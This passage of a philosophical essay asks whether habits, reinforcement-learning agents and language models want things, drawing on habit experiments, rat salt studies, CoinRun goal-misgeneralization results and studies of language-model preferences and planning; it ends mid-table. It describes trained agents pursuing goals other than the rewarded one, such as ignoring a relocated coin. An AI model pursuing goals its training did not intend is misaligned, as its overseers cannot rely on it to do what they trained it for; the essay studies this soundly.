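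The model that best fitted these results combined working memory with a slow process that strengthened whichever key the person pressed, by the same amount whether the feedback was "correct" or "incorrect". It fitted better than a model that combined working memory with value learning, including in a version of the task where the feedback was sometimes misleading.

The slow process alone performs at chance. But if working memory steers a person toward good choices often enough, the slow process repeats those choices and comes to favor them. In many ordinary learning tasks, the result looks just like value learning, which may be why researchers have interpreted it that way.

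Collins doesn't rule out that people also cache values. A model with working memory, value learning and repetition could reproduce the pattern of mistakes too, although it fitted the data less well. Pressing a key for the same picture 10 to 15 times is very different from driving home every day for years. The results show that slow learning from feedback need not involve stored values, but they don't establish what the driver's brain stores.

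In *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) trained people for longer and separated repetition from reward. In one task, they varied how often people chose an option and how much it was worth independently. In another, they told people what to choose and gave no reward. The more often people chose an option in training, the more habitual that choice was in the later test, and the results suggest that habits can form without external reward.

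The unrewarded task is a problem even for the weakest claim about habit and desire, that a past desire formed the habit. The participants could have formed the habit without ever wanting anything that the particular choice produced, though they presumably repeated the choice because they wanted to follow the instructions.

### Popcorn with the wrong hand

The cinema popcorn study, in which people with a strong habit ate about as much stale popcorn as fresh, had a second experiment. Neal and colleagues gave each of 89 people at a campus cinema a box with a handle on one side and told them which hand to hold it in. Some therefore ate with their usual hand and others with their nondominant hand.

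People with a strong habit who used their usual hand ate about 9 percentage points more of the box when the popcorn was stale, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those who used their other hand ate about 13 points less when it was stale, though this fell just short of statistical significance. Both groups disliked the stale popcorn. Using the other hand apparently interrupted the habit and let their dislike affect how much they ate. It didn't seem to work by drawing their attention to the popcorn, because it made no clear difference to how well they remembered the film trailers.

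People with weak habits should have eaten less stale popcorn than fresh whichever hand they used, but with the nondominant hand they ate the same amount of both. Neal and colleagues suggest that these people were already eating so little that they could hardly eat less.

Unlike rats in a standard devaluation test, the cinema-goers tasted the stale popcorn as they ate. A cached-value learner would have lowered its estimate after each handful and gradually eaten less, unless years of cinema visits had left it with a very low learning rate. A repetition learner would have kept eating. The similar totals for stale and fresh popcorn therefore fit repetition slightly better. But the researchers weighed the boxes only before and after the trailers, so the totals don't show whether people slowed down.

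The habitual eaters may also have been getting something they wanted. *On How Definitions of Habits Can Complicate Habit Research* suggests that a film may feel incomplete without popcorn to people who always eat it at the cinema, so they might put up with the bad taste for the sake of the whole experience. This fits Neal and colleagues' own finding that people with stronger habits were more likely to choose abstract descriptions of eating popcorn, such as "part of the movie experience", over concrete ones such as chewing.

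The nondominant-hand result makes this explanation less likely, since people can complete the cinema experience by eating with either hand. Still, eating awkwardly may have made the experience less enjoyable and so less worth the bad taste. A better test would let people eat normally but remove the experience they supposedly want, perhaps by stopping the film and leaving them in their seats with the popcorn.

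### The difficulty of creating habits in the laboratory

If repetition alone creates habits that don't depend on outcomes, they should be easy to produce in a laboratory. In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues seemed to produce such habits in 31 people who pressed keys for snacks. After one day of training, people pressed less for a snack they had just eaten their fill of. After three days, being full had less effect on how much they pressed.

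de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, then reported five failures to produce habits by extra training. In one experiment, people pressed foot pedals to avoid unpleasant shocks to their wrists. Some practiced twice with each signal and others 33 times. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the participants that no more shocks would come there. The extra practice did not make people more likely to go on pressing the useless pedal.

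Two of the experiments repeated Tricomi and colleagues' procedure. In the second, people who trained for one day made about 2,100 presses on average, and people who trained for three days made about 11,400. After eating their fill of one snack, both groups cut back equally on pressing for it. In a faster test, where each picture appeared for only 0.8 seconds, participants responded about 22 times out of 27 for the snack they still wanted and fewer than three times for the other.

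The one effect of the longer training was that people who had trained for three days agreed more strongly that they pressed without having to consciously remember to. Their pressing seems to have become more of a habit in the everyday sense while still depending on what they wanted.

Later attempts, including a study by Pool and colleagues in several laboratories, also found that longer training made no difference. Some researchers think people form habits so quickly that even brief training produces as much habitual behavior as the test can detect. *The evaluation of devaluation* describes this explanation but instead attributes the supposed habits to flawed tests, in which the researchers had failed to make the reward worthless. Its experiment used money instead of food and again found no effect of longer training.

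It is hard to make a snack worthless to a person. *Binary Theorizing Does Not Account for Action Control* points out that people may like popcorn for its smell, for its feel in the mouth, or because eating it fills the time. Being full might remove only some of these attractions, so someone who keeps eating may be acting on a desire that the experimenter overlooked.

Some methods do seem to reveal habits in people. In *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits*, participants had to switch between two sets of learned responses. Those who had practiced one set much more were biased toward it when they responded within about half a second to one second. The bias was largely gone when they responded at around three seconds. So people probably do acquire responses that don't depend on what they currently want, but can usually override them if they have time. The walker who turns toward the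 old address has time to override the habit, but is thinking about something else.

The failures may have other causes. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* notes that everyday habits develop over weeks or months in familiar places, whereas training in most experiments is brief and takes place in an unfamiliar laboratory. Different tests may also measure different things. Nebe and colleagues compared several measures of habit and found no evidence that they overlapped, and no connection with the habits people reported in daily life.

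Shenhav, who helped develop the value-free model, now doubts that habits cover as much of daily life as researchers assume. In a talk that Hadi (2026) describes in *The Affective Gradient Hypothesis (Amitai Shenhav)*, he argued that even toothbrushing involves several goals at once and frequent interruptions, and he finds it far-fetched that people have a ready-made response for every combination. Shenhav's *The affective gradient hypothesis* proposes that anticipated feelings drive all motivated behavior. If he is right, most actions that people call habits aren't habits in the laboratory sense, and they express desires because people do them to feel better or to avoid feeling worse.

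The argument from toothbrushing shows only that a habit can't control the whole performance. Someone might adjust to an interruption by thinking about it and still move the brush from tooth to tooth out of habit. *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits* also provides evidence that people underestimate habits. It followed 112 students' coffee drinking and found that the strength of their habit predicted it at least as well as inner states did, although the students emphasized inner states in their explanations. But a student with a steady liking for coffee would also drink it often and so develop a strong habit. The finding therefore makes passing moods a less likely explanation for the coffee drinking but doesn't rule out a lasting desire for coffee.

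### Wanting salt for the first time

Both kinds of stored habit come from the agent's past, either from the rewards it received or the actions it performed. Some motivation doesn't depend on the past in this way. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) made rats suddenly attracted to something they had only ever found repulsive.

In their experiment, a metal lever slid out of the wall with a distinctive sound, and a tube then delivered a solution about three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. The rats made disgusted faces and learned to retreat from the lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall. A second lever signaled sugar, which they liked, and a third signaled nothing.

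After at least 50 such pairings, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that mimic the body's signals of sodium deficiency, a state the rats had never been in before. At the next test, the salt lever came out but no salt followed. The rats approached, sniffed and nibbled the lever the first time it appeared, and they pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their interest in the other two levers did not increase. Once their sodium levels had recovered, the salt lever lost much of its attraction, although they had not tasted the extremely salty solution again.

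A cached value can't explain this. Suppose the learning rate is 0.5 and each dose of salt originally counted as a reward of −10. After 50 doses, the salt lever's value would be very close to −10, and it would still be that low when the lever first reappeared. Even if salt now counted as +10, the next dose would raise the lever's value only to about 0. Stored repetition can't explain it either, since the rats had practiced retreating.

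Storing separate values for different bodily states doesn't explain why the rats eagerly approached the salt lever. It would keep their bad experiences from counting when they lacked sodium, but they had never been in that state before, so the lever's stored value for it should have been zero. Their experience with the sugar lever doesn't explain why only the salt lever became more attractive. Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that approaching the sugar lever may have prepared the rats to find another lever attractive, but the third lever was just as similar to the sugar lever.

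Robinson and Berridge's explanation is that the brain recalculates a cue's pull, called incentive salience, each time the animal meets the cue, by combining what the animal has learned about it with the animal's current bodily state. According to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, the psychologist Frederick Toates had suggested in the 1980s that reward cues and bodily states interact in this way. The smell of food, for instance, attracts a hungry animal much more than a full one.

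The rats therefore seem to have kept a record of which outcome each lever predicted. Cached values contain no such record. But the rats don't seem to have been planning. In training, the salt arrived whether or not they approached the lever, so they had no reason to believe that approaching or nibbling it would get them any. They predicted the salt and were drawn to the lever that signaled it, without choosing an action as a means of getting it.

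This is good evidence that a desire can drive behavior without an instrumental belief. A hungry person may linger at a bakery window after closing time, knowing that this won't get them any bread, and the lingering still expresses a desire for bread. Similarly, the rats' behavior depended on what salt was worth to them at the time and changed as soon as that worth did.

It even changed faster than some goal-directed behavior. Rats have to drink sugar solution while thirsty before thirst affects how they work for it, but the salt-deprived rats needed no such experience. Responding promptly to a change in an outcome's worth therefore doesn't require planning, and planners don't always do it.

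Although the rats gnawed on the metal lever, wanting the lever for itself would not explain their behavior. It attracted them only while they lacked sodium, and the levers for sugar and for nothing did not become more attractive in the same way. The rats' faces also suggest that they anticipated something pleasant. Near the end of the lever's appearances, more than 80 percent of them licked their lips or paws as rats do when they taste something good, although they had not yet tasted the salt while short of sodium. That fits Carruthers's view of desire as anticipated pleasure.

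The experiment counts against premise 1 of the argument that only planners want things, but not against the weaker version, which requires no instrumental belief, only that the action come from valuing the outcome. The rats could value salt because they connected the lever with it. The cached-value learner and the repetition learner choose without connecting the lever to food or anything else, so the rats' behavior is no reason to think these learners desire food.

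Incentive salience may also explain why some habits seem full of desire. *The Addict in Us all* argues that habits and the desires produced by incentive salience often occur together, but that each can operate without the other. A smoker may reach for a cigarette after dinner because seeing the packet makes them want one, out of habit, or both. *Framing as a mechanism to overcome the temptation of bad habits* argues that temptation still matters in well-established bad habits. If so, the smoker's behavior can express a desire even though the habit alone does not.

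Changing a person's bodily state could help separate the two. If someone who eats chips in front of the television every night eats fewer after a large dinner, the habit alone doesn't determine how much they eat. In both popcorn experiments, hungrier people ate slightly more, but chance could explain the difference, and there was no sign that a strong habit made hunger matter less.

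## What a model-free learner or a fixed policy could want

If the cached-value learner wants something when it presses the lever, it could want the press itself, the click of the lever, the food, or the reward of 10. These always occur together during training, so the pressing fits a desire for any of them, and an experimenter can find out which one matters only by separating them.

### The reward and the things that earn it

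If an engineer rewires the lever so that food still arrives but the reward is 0, the learner soon stops pressing, just as it did when the food became worthless. If the engineer instead removes the food and keeps sending the reward of 10, the next press raises the value to about 9.69 and the pressing continues. Silencing the click changes nothing. Over several presses, then, the learner's behavior depends only on the reward, so reward looks like the best candidate for what the learner wants.

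But the learner doesn't seek reward when it chooses. Suppose the engineer adds a button that delivers a reward of 100. A planner that valued reward could choose the button without first pressing it by accident. The learner ignores it, as it ignored the second lever, until an accidental press raises the button's value to 50. It then has a second habit, formed in the same way as the first.

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues more generally that a trained agent does not aim at reward. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* quotes his description of reward as "chiseling cognition into the agent's network". Reward strengthens whatever process led to it, and the resulting policy need not represent reward or choose actions because they bring it. Similarly, a music student whose teacher praises good rhythm may end up caring about rhythm, praise, or neither.

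The reply that quotes Turner supports a narrower version of his claim, that a policy trained by current methods does not *necessarily* act to maximize reward. This version is easier to defend because training might also strengthen thoughts about reward in an agent that already had them. The narrower claim is enough to show that anyone who says a policy wants reward needs more evidence than the fact that reward trained it.

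The argument applies more clearly to the frozen policy, which contains no quantity that stands for reward, than to the cached-value learner, whose 9.375 is an estimate of reward. Even so, people don't usually want the scores they use to compare options. A diner who chooses a restaurant they rated 9 over one they rated 7 wants a good meal, not a high rating. But the diner can also say what was good about the meals, while the learner has only the number. If the learner doesn't want reward, the pressing is the only other thing involved in its choice that it could want.

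A differently designed agent might treat reward signals as evidence about value instead of as the target, as de Font Reaulx proposes. In one example, someone wants a donut, reads that it contains 600 calories, and wants it less. The person has received no reward, so the change comes from inference. A cached-value learner would have to eat the donut and find it less rewarding before wanting it less.

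### The agent that ran past the coin

The best-known experiment on what a trained policy pursues uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used an actor-critic method to train neural networks to play it from the pixels on the screen. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which in training always lay at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

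An observer who had watched only the training could have predicted every run by assuming that the agents wanted the coin. Moving the coin showed that they had been responding to something that accompanied it. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, which occurs when an agent keeps its abilities in new situations but pursues a goal other than the one its training rewarded.

How often an agent gets something is therefore poor evidence that the agent wants it. *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, reports that an agent trained in the usual way got the relocated coin in 59.13 percent of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50 percent. The study suggests that the small difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues also found that their agents missed the coin a little less often than a policy that couldn't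 see it would have, so they may still have been weakly attracted to coins.

If the agents weren't after the coin, they might have been trying to reach the wall or to move right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the agent pass through the end wall. It reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right. But the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just to the left of the wall, where the coin had been in training. Across 950 images from different stages of levels, the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference to these estimates.

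This result is awkward for Haas's theory. The critic's estimates are expected values, so the theory implies that the agent wants to be at the wall, yet the agent leaves the wall every time. The critic doesn't choose the actions, so the policy can move the agent away from states the critic values highly. A stored value is a plausible desire only if it helps determine the agent's choices. The lever learner's cached value meets this condition, unlike the CoinRun critic's estimates.

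Another of Langosco and colleagues' games shows that a policy can keep pursuing a means after it stops being useful. The agent collects keys to open chests and is rewarded only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although it could use only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying.

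This agent's behavior is closer to a habit of approaching anything that looks like a key than to wanting keys for their own sake, as a miser wants money. A miser who learned that a coin was only a picture of a coin would stop reaching for it.

More varied training can change what a policy pursues. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 percent of training levels, the agents became much more likely to go to it in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of each level learned to find them anywhere. The 2023 study also tested an agent that kept learning in the new levels without any information about reward. It went back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent got stuck.

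Turning back for the coin is better evidence that the agent wants it than running into it, because the agent has to move against the direction that led to reward in training. But a fixed policy that had learned to find coins anywhere would presumably keep collecting them after they became worthless. It would have a definite object, which the lever-presser lacks, but it wouldn't respond to that object's worth.

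### How far behavior can identify a goal

Langosco and colleagues also offer a formal way to decide whether a policy is pursuing a goal at all. It compares two explanations of the path τ that the policy takes:

p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R) and p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d).

The first is the probability of the path if the policy is pursuing some reward R, averaged over the candidate rewards. The second is the probability of the path if the policy is following some rule d, which Langosco and colleagues call a device. In both, η is how plausible each candidate reward or rule is before anyone sees the path. The policy counts as goal-directed if the first probability is higher.

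In a test on a small grid, the method assigned a 0.9999 probability of being an agent to a policy that went to where the goal had been in training. It assigned a probability of only about 0.07 to a policy that had memorized one route and moved randomly when it started somewhere else. The method therefore distinguishes pursuing the wrong goal from no longer acting coherently.

This gives a precise form to Dennett's idea of desire as the best prediction, but the answer depends on the prior plausibilities, and Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that useful ones are generally hard to define. A desire to press and a bare rule fit the frozen policy at the lever equally well, so the choice between them will depend on which seemed more plausible beforehand.

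*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that this problem is unavoidable. Any behavior is consistent with a reward of zero for everything, since no action is then better than another. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees fits the goal of setting it to 20 degrees. Abel and colleagues conclude that a system has a goal only relative to a frame, a set of prior choices about things like where the system ends and what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal.

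Whether a fixed policy adapts also depends on the standard used. It adapts if responding differently to different situations is enough, but not if it has to change how it responds to the same situation. Anyone who argues that a fixed policy can't want anything because it can't adapt is using the second standard and needs to defend that choice.

Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. Once the coin has moved, "go right" predicts the CoinRun agent's behavior correctly and "get the coin" does not, so anyone trying to predict what the agent will do next has reason to prefer "go right". Such experiments can rule out many possible objects of desire, but they can't settle whether the agent wants to go right or just does so.

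### Intentions without planning

In *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, Ashton and Franklin (2025) argue that model-free agents' lack of planning doesn't rule out intentions, since people do many things intentionally without deliberating. They compare these agents to System 1, psychologists' term for fast, intuitive thinking, as opposed to the slow, effortful thinking of System 2.

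Ashton and Franklin start from a definition by the legal philosopher R. A. Duff, on which someone who intends an outcome wants it, believes their action might produce it, and acts because of that belief. They think an agent could count as wanting whatever outcome its reward function directly rewards. Training made the agent more likely to choose actions that made that outcome more likely. They suggest that acting on the resulting policy could therefore satisfy the two conditions about belief, but admit that this may stretch the concept of belief too far.

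Saying that a cached-value learner believes pressing brings food does seem to stretch the concept of belief. An agent with that belief would combine it with other information, and so would stop pressing on learning that the food was worthless. Ashton and Franklin's comparison with human habits also gives less support than it seems to. They draw on the philosopher Markus Schlosser, who holds that a person acts intentionally only if they have a conscious intention at the time or consciously formed a relevant one earlier. A driver who turns left by habit may once have decided on that route, but the cached-value learner first pressed through trial and error, without deciding to.

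Part of Ashton and Franklin's case is legal. Competition law, for example, often prohibits conduct intended to drive other companies out of business, and they warn that nobody could enforce such laws against algorithms without some way to identify an algorithm's intent. This is a good reason for courts to adopt a workable test, but a court can treat a company as intending something without settling whether the company has a mind.

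Ashton and Franklin conclude that model-free agents may count as intentional only when considered together with their training environment. The policy doesn't record what its actions were for, but its training history does. In the lever case, that history shows that pressing brought food and food brought reward.

CoinRun exposes a weakness in this proposal. Only the coin brought a reward in training, which implies that the agent should intend to get the coin. But when the coin is no longer at the end of the level, the agent runs past it. Ashton and Franklin could say that the agent intends to get the coin but goes about it badly, like someone who runs to the wrong platform to catch a train. That person, however, would change platforms on seeing the train, whereas the agent keeps running with the coin in view. If the intention makes no difference even then, it explains little about what the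 agent does.

The appeal to training also makes it hard to separate intended results from side effects. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender system designed to keep users engaged might intend to change their preferences, if changing them is necessary for engagement. People who intend an end usually intend the steps they know are necessary. But as Ashton and Franklin recognize, a simple model-free agent can't trace those steps, so an outside observer has to. The observer's analysis can show how the system increases engagement, but not that the system aimed to change preferences.

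### A test of disappointment

On another test of intention, from Duff, people intend the effects whose absence would make their action a failure in their own eyes at the time. Ashton and Franklin suggest adapting this into a test for aims "based on disappointment" for agents that have value functions. They don't develop the test, but the lever example shows what it could reveal.

The planner predicts food when it presses. If none arrives, it can compare its prediction with the outcome and identify food as what is missing. The cached-value learner predicts only an amount of reward. If nothing arrives, its prediction error is 0 − 9.375 = −9.375, which shows that the outcome was worse than predicted but not what was missing. The frozen policy makes no predictions, so it cannot detect a shortfall.

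Substituting one outcome for another makes the difference clearer. Suppose the lever delivers water worth 10 instead of food worth 10.

| What happens after the press | Planner | Cached-value learner | Frozen policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food worth 10 arrives | Prediction correct | Error of +0.625 | Registers nothing |
| Nothing arrives | Food missing | Error of −9.375 | Registers nothing |
| Water worth 10 arrives | Food missing, but the result is as good | Error of +0.625 | Registers nothing |
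| Food arrives but has become worthless | Would not have pressed | Error of −9.375 | Registers nothing |

The learner's error is the same whether it gets water or good food, and the same whether it gets worthless food or nothing. So the arrival of food does not in itself affect whether a press counts as a failure. If the test identifies any aim in the learner, that aim is reward rather than food.

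A negative error alone doesn't show that the learner is disappointed. A program that forecasts 9 millimeters of rain on a dry day also has an error of −9, but it isn't disappointed. The learner differs from the program because its error makes it less likely to press the lever again, so the error serves to evaluate the action. But that evaluation depends on what the learner expected. If the lever gives 5 instead of 10, the error is −4.375, although 5 is still much better than the 2 it would get from grooming. Similarly, someone who expects a large bonus and receives a small one may be disappointed, but they wouldn't conclude that going to work was a mistake.

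In the CoinRun agent, the critic's estimate is highest just before the wall and lower once the agent has passed through it. If falling short of the critic's estimate counts as disappointment, then going through the wall counts as a failure, yet the agent does it every time. The test can identify what an agent is after only if the part that registers failure influences the part that acts. In a frozen actor-critic agent, the critic doesn't influence the actor, even if an engineer leaves the critic running.

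### Two chess networks that play the same moves

Training history might still matter when behavior can't settle what a system wants. Two chess networks whose training has ended could play the same move in every position despite having learned differently. Suppose one learned by reinforcement, playing many games and receiving a reward of 1 for each win. The other learned by imitating the evaluations of a chess engine, a program that searches ahead for good moves, as did a network that Ruoss and colleagues trained in 2024. The question is whether the first network wants to win and the second doesn't.

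By a purely behavioral standard, a model-free learner and a fixed policy that behave identically can't differ in what they want, just as two programs that play tic-tac-toe identically can't. Dung points out that people can sometimes understand a chess program better by attributing goals to it, such as capturing the opponent's queen.

Butlin would distinguish the reinforcement learner from the imitator by how they learned. On his account, only the reinforcement learner is an agent with a goal, because the imitator's training did not depend on the results of its own moves.

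The two training histories set different standards of success. Suppose the engine misjudges a position, and both networks play a move that the engine rates poorly but that wins the game. The reinforcement learner has succeeded by the standard of its training, but the imitator has made an error, because it was trained to match the engine. But Butlin's own examples show that having such a standard isn't enough for having a goal. A heart, unlike a glacier, can do its job well or badly, but it isn't an agent.

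The imitator's training may also have had some connection to winning. The engine rates a move highly because the move tends to lead to a win, so the imitator indirectly receives information about what moves lead to. A child who learns chess entirely from a teacher's corrections may want to win as much as one who learns by playing. Butlin could reply that the child also wants other things, such as to beat the teacher, and that the imitator has nothing comparable. But that reply relies on the child's present state of mind rather than on how the child was taught.

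Theories that tie desire to a value inside the network may even reverse Butlin's verdict. The imitator rates each move by the engine's estimate of how well it will turn out, which looks like an expected value, and plays the highest-rated move. The reinforcement learner might store only tendencies to play certain moves, like the frozen policy at the lever. If desire requires choosing by expected value, the imitator is the better candidate for having one, even though it never received a reward for winning.

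How each network was trained would matter if training resumed. If the rules changed so that the player who is checkmated wins, the reinforcement learner would gradually start trying to get checkmated, while the imitator would do so only if someone also changed the engine's evaluations. But this difference depends on the learning algorithm, which plays no part in a finished network's moves, and an engineer could attach either algorithm to either network.

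Now suppose the two networks have identical connections, and an engineer mixes up their files. If history alone makes one of them want to win, examining the files could not reveal which one it is. A difference in history alone can be real, as it is between a genuine banknote and a perfect forgery. But a desire to win should help explain why a network plays a certain move, whereas nobody expects a banknote's origin to explain how it burns. Since the same connections produce the same move in both files, a difference in desire would explain nothing about either network's play. The histories explain only how each network came to play this way, which is also what reward explains in Dretske's account.

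Training history alone therefore doesn't seem enough to make one of the networks want to win. If one network computed future positions internally and the other recognized good moves without doing so, that present difference would matter more than how either had learned.

### Language models with fixed weights

Large language models are the most widely used fixed policies. Developers first train them to predict text, then usually apply reinforcement learning to make highly rated responses more likely. In ordinary use, a deployed model is like the frozen policy in that it receives no reward and its conversations don't change its weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned.

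The comparison is also misleading because the frozen policy responds only to whether the lever is present, whereas a language model responds to all the text it receives. If someone asks a model to plan a picnic and then mentions a storm warning, it can suggest an indoor lunch without further training. A fixed policy can thus respond at once to news about an outcome if its input includes the news. The frozen policy fails the devaluation test because its rule ignores such news, not because the rule is fixed.

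Language models can also do better on the disappointment test. A model that is looking for a file can report that the file is missing and search elsewhere. Unlike a prediction error, the report identifies what is missing. But a model trained on human writing could apologize for a missing file whether or not it had been trying to find one. Searching elsewhere is stronger evidence that the model was trying to find the file, as it was in the coin example.

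Philosophers disagree about whether such behavior amounts to desire. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) look for internal representations and dispositions to act. They argue that language models meet important conditions from several theories of representation. That would remove one obstacle to saying that models want things, since the lever learner fell short mainly because it represented no outcome. But a model can represent an outcome without being disposed to act on it, so the dispositions matter just as much.

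Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, examine the view that models only pass on what people have written, as a photocopier does. To the objection that models produce new text, they reply that this text may take its meaning from the human text behind it. Cases in which a model seems to refer to something new are harder to explain that way. One response is to adopt interpretationism. This makes it easy for a model to qualify as having beliefs and desires, but, as in the lever case, we still have to decide which circumstances the interpretation must cover.

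*AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies dispositional and interpretationist theories to language agents, programs that use a language model to decide what a character does. One agent's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. Over the day, the agent had many conversations that would make little sense together without that goal, and the plans for the party gradually developed. This behavior is much more flexible than pressing a lever. But the goal came from a few words in the description, and an agent with the same weights and a different description would have pursued something else. If the agent wanted a party, the desire belonged to the whole program, including its description, rather than to the language model alone.

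#### Whether stated preferences motivate

Researchers can also measure a model's preferences by having it choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes. The choices usually form a consistent ranking. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tests whether these preferences motivate behavior. The study obtained rankings from seven models, covering outcomes such as saving the lives of various animals or adopting various policies. The rankings correctly predicted about 94 percent of the choices not used to fit them.

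They then gave each model writing tasks, including essays, translations and summaries of grant proposals, and told it that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its entry won a competition. The outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking in half the cases and from the bottom third in the other half. A panel of other language models compared the entries without knowing which were written for the higher-ranked outcomes.

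| What differed between the two prompts | How often the panel preferred the first |
|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| An instruction to make the greatest effort, against no such instruction | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer, against "a skilled" one | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome, against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The others show that the models could write better or worse than their default, and that the panel could detect the difference. *do llms have desires*, a plain-language account of the study, reports that even the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives didn't improve the writing.

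This is close to the test that Heyes and Dickinson recommend for animals. The experimenters tell the model in the prompt that better work leads to the outcome, and they vary how much the model appears to want that outcome. If the ranking expressed a desire, the quality of the work should have varied too. Like the CoinRun critic's estimates, the ranking is orderly and measurable but has no detectable influence on how well the model works.

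Readers of the online account raised several objections, including that the models might have recognized that the competition was fake. The researchers reply that harmful outcomes in the same prompts did affect the writing, and that suspicion rarely appeared in the models' written reasoning. This reply is only partly convincing, because training against harmful requests could make a model respond to a mention of bioweapons whether or not it believed the story. The researchers also did not compare the models with people, who might not write a better essay either if a stranger promised to save elephants in return.

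Other evidence suggests that models' preferences have some influence on their behavior. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their advice about donations and some of their refusals, though the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), models' reports of how motivated they were to do various tasks fitted the tasks they went on to choose. The researchers behind the writing study suspect that a model's report of liking a task may be a prediction of how well it will do. That is possible, but it wouldn't show that the liking isn't real, since people also often like what they are good at.

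The researchers propose assuming by default that these models have no desires. Their results justify the narrower conclusion that ranking one outcome above another in a questionnaire is weak evidence of wanting it. Asking for more effort had a strong effect, which could be because the models wanted to do as they were told, or because training had simply linked such instructions to the longer and more elaborate writing that the models produced.

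Looking inside the models may not settle what they want. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that methods for matching a model's internal states to beliefs and desires are too fragile unless researchers ground them in what the model does. For example, someone who examined only the CoinRun critic's estimates would have concluded that the agent wanted to stay at the wall.

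A model that runs errands could face a closer equivalent of the lever test. Suppose a user asks it to order a book as a birthday present for a friend, and while comparing sellers it finds a message in which the friend mentions already owning the book. A policy of ordering whatever the user names would still place the order. If the model instead stopped and suggested another present, it would be responding to what the book was for, without any change to its weights and without first seeing the present fail.

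That would show that the model's actions depend on an outcome it represents, but not whether it cares about the friend's pleasure or about doing what the user wants. To tell these apart, an experimenter could have the user say that the present is only a formality and any book will do. If the model still tried to find a book the friend would enjoy, it would be more plausible that it wanted the friend to be pleased.

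## Planning inside networks trained without a model

The cached-value learner at the lever can't predict food because it stores only two numbers. A large neural network can store far more, and if predicting outcomes helps it collect reward, training may produce that ability without anyone having built it in. "Model-free" describes how engineers built or trained a system, not what the finished network computes. The planners-only standard depends on what the network computes, because it requires that an action come from valuing an outcome the agent represents.

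A prediction inside a network isn't enough to meet the standard. The network might never use it, or might use it without valuing the predicted outcome, as a weather program uses a wind forecast to predict waves.

### An agent that plays better after a pause

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes until each one sits on a target. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one wrong move can make a level impossible to solve. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) used a model-free actor-critic method to train a recurrent network, which carries activity from one step to the next. They gave it no model of the game and no search procedure. It solved 99 percent of new levels from the easiest set, while three networks designed to mirror a planning procedure solved between 56 and 84 percent.

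The researchers then made the trained network wait for up to ten steps at the start of a level. Its moves had no effect during these steps, so the board stayed the same while the network went on computing. Waiting improved its success on medium-difficulty levels by about 5 percent. A simpler recurrent network didn't improve, and neither would the cached-value learner, since looking up a stored number again gives the same number.

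Guez and colleagues deliberately define planning by effects such as improvement with extra time. They ask whether a definition should exclude a network that had learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly. An engineer may have no reason to exclude it, but the planners-only standard depends on what produces an action. Extra time might also help a network apply complicated rules of thumb without predicting anything. The improvement therefore suggests planning but doesn't show that the network represents an outcome, let alone values one.

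### Reading a plan and changing it

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined the internals of a network of the same design. They first worked out what a plan in Sokoban might contain. For each square, it could specify whether and from which direction the agent will later step onto the square, and whether and in which direction the agent will push a box off it. Each of these two features has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never.

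Bush and colleagues then checked whether the network's activity contained the answers. Each layer of the network holds 32 numbers for every square of the board. They trained probes, simple programs that compute one weighted sum of those numbers for each possible answer and pick the answer with the highest sum. These probes did far better than probes that saw only the board, so the network must have done most of the computation itself. The probes' answers, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

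The paths formed over several rounds of computation, growing forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often in several places at once. In some levels, the network first formed a short but impossible route, then replaced it with a longer one. In others, it switched a box to a different target. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps, the paths predicted its later actions more accurately.

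Finally, Bush and colleagues altered the plans. A probe's weights for an answer also show how to change the network's activity toward that answer, so adding the weights for "never" to a square's 32 numbers should remove that square from the plan. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, marked squares on the short route as "never", and added the direction that begins the long route. They counted a trial as successful if the agent took the long route and still solved the level. For comparison, they made random changes of similar size.

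| Layer altered | Agent takes the long route | Same, with random changes | Agent pushes a box the long way | Same, with random changes |
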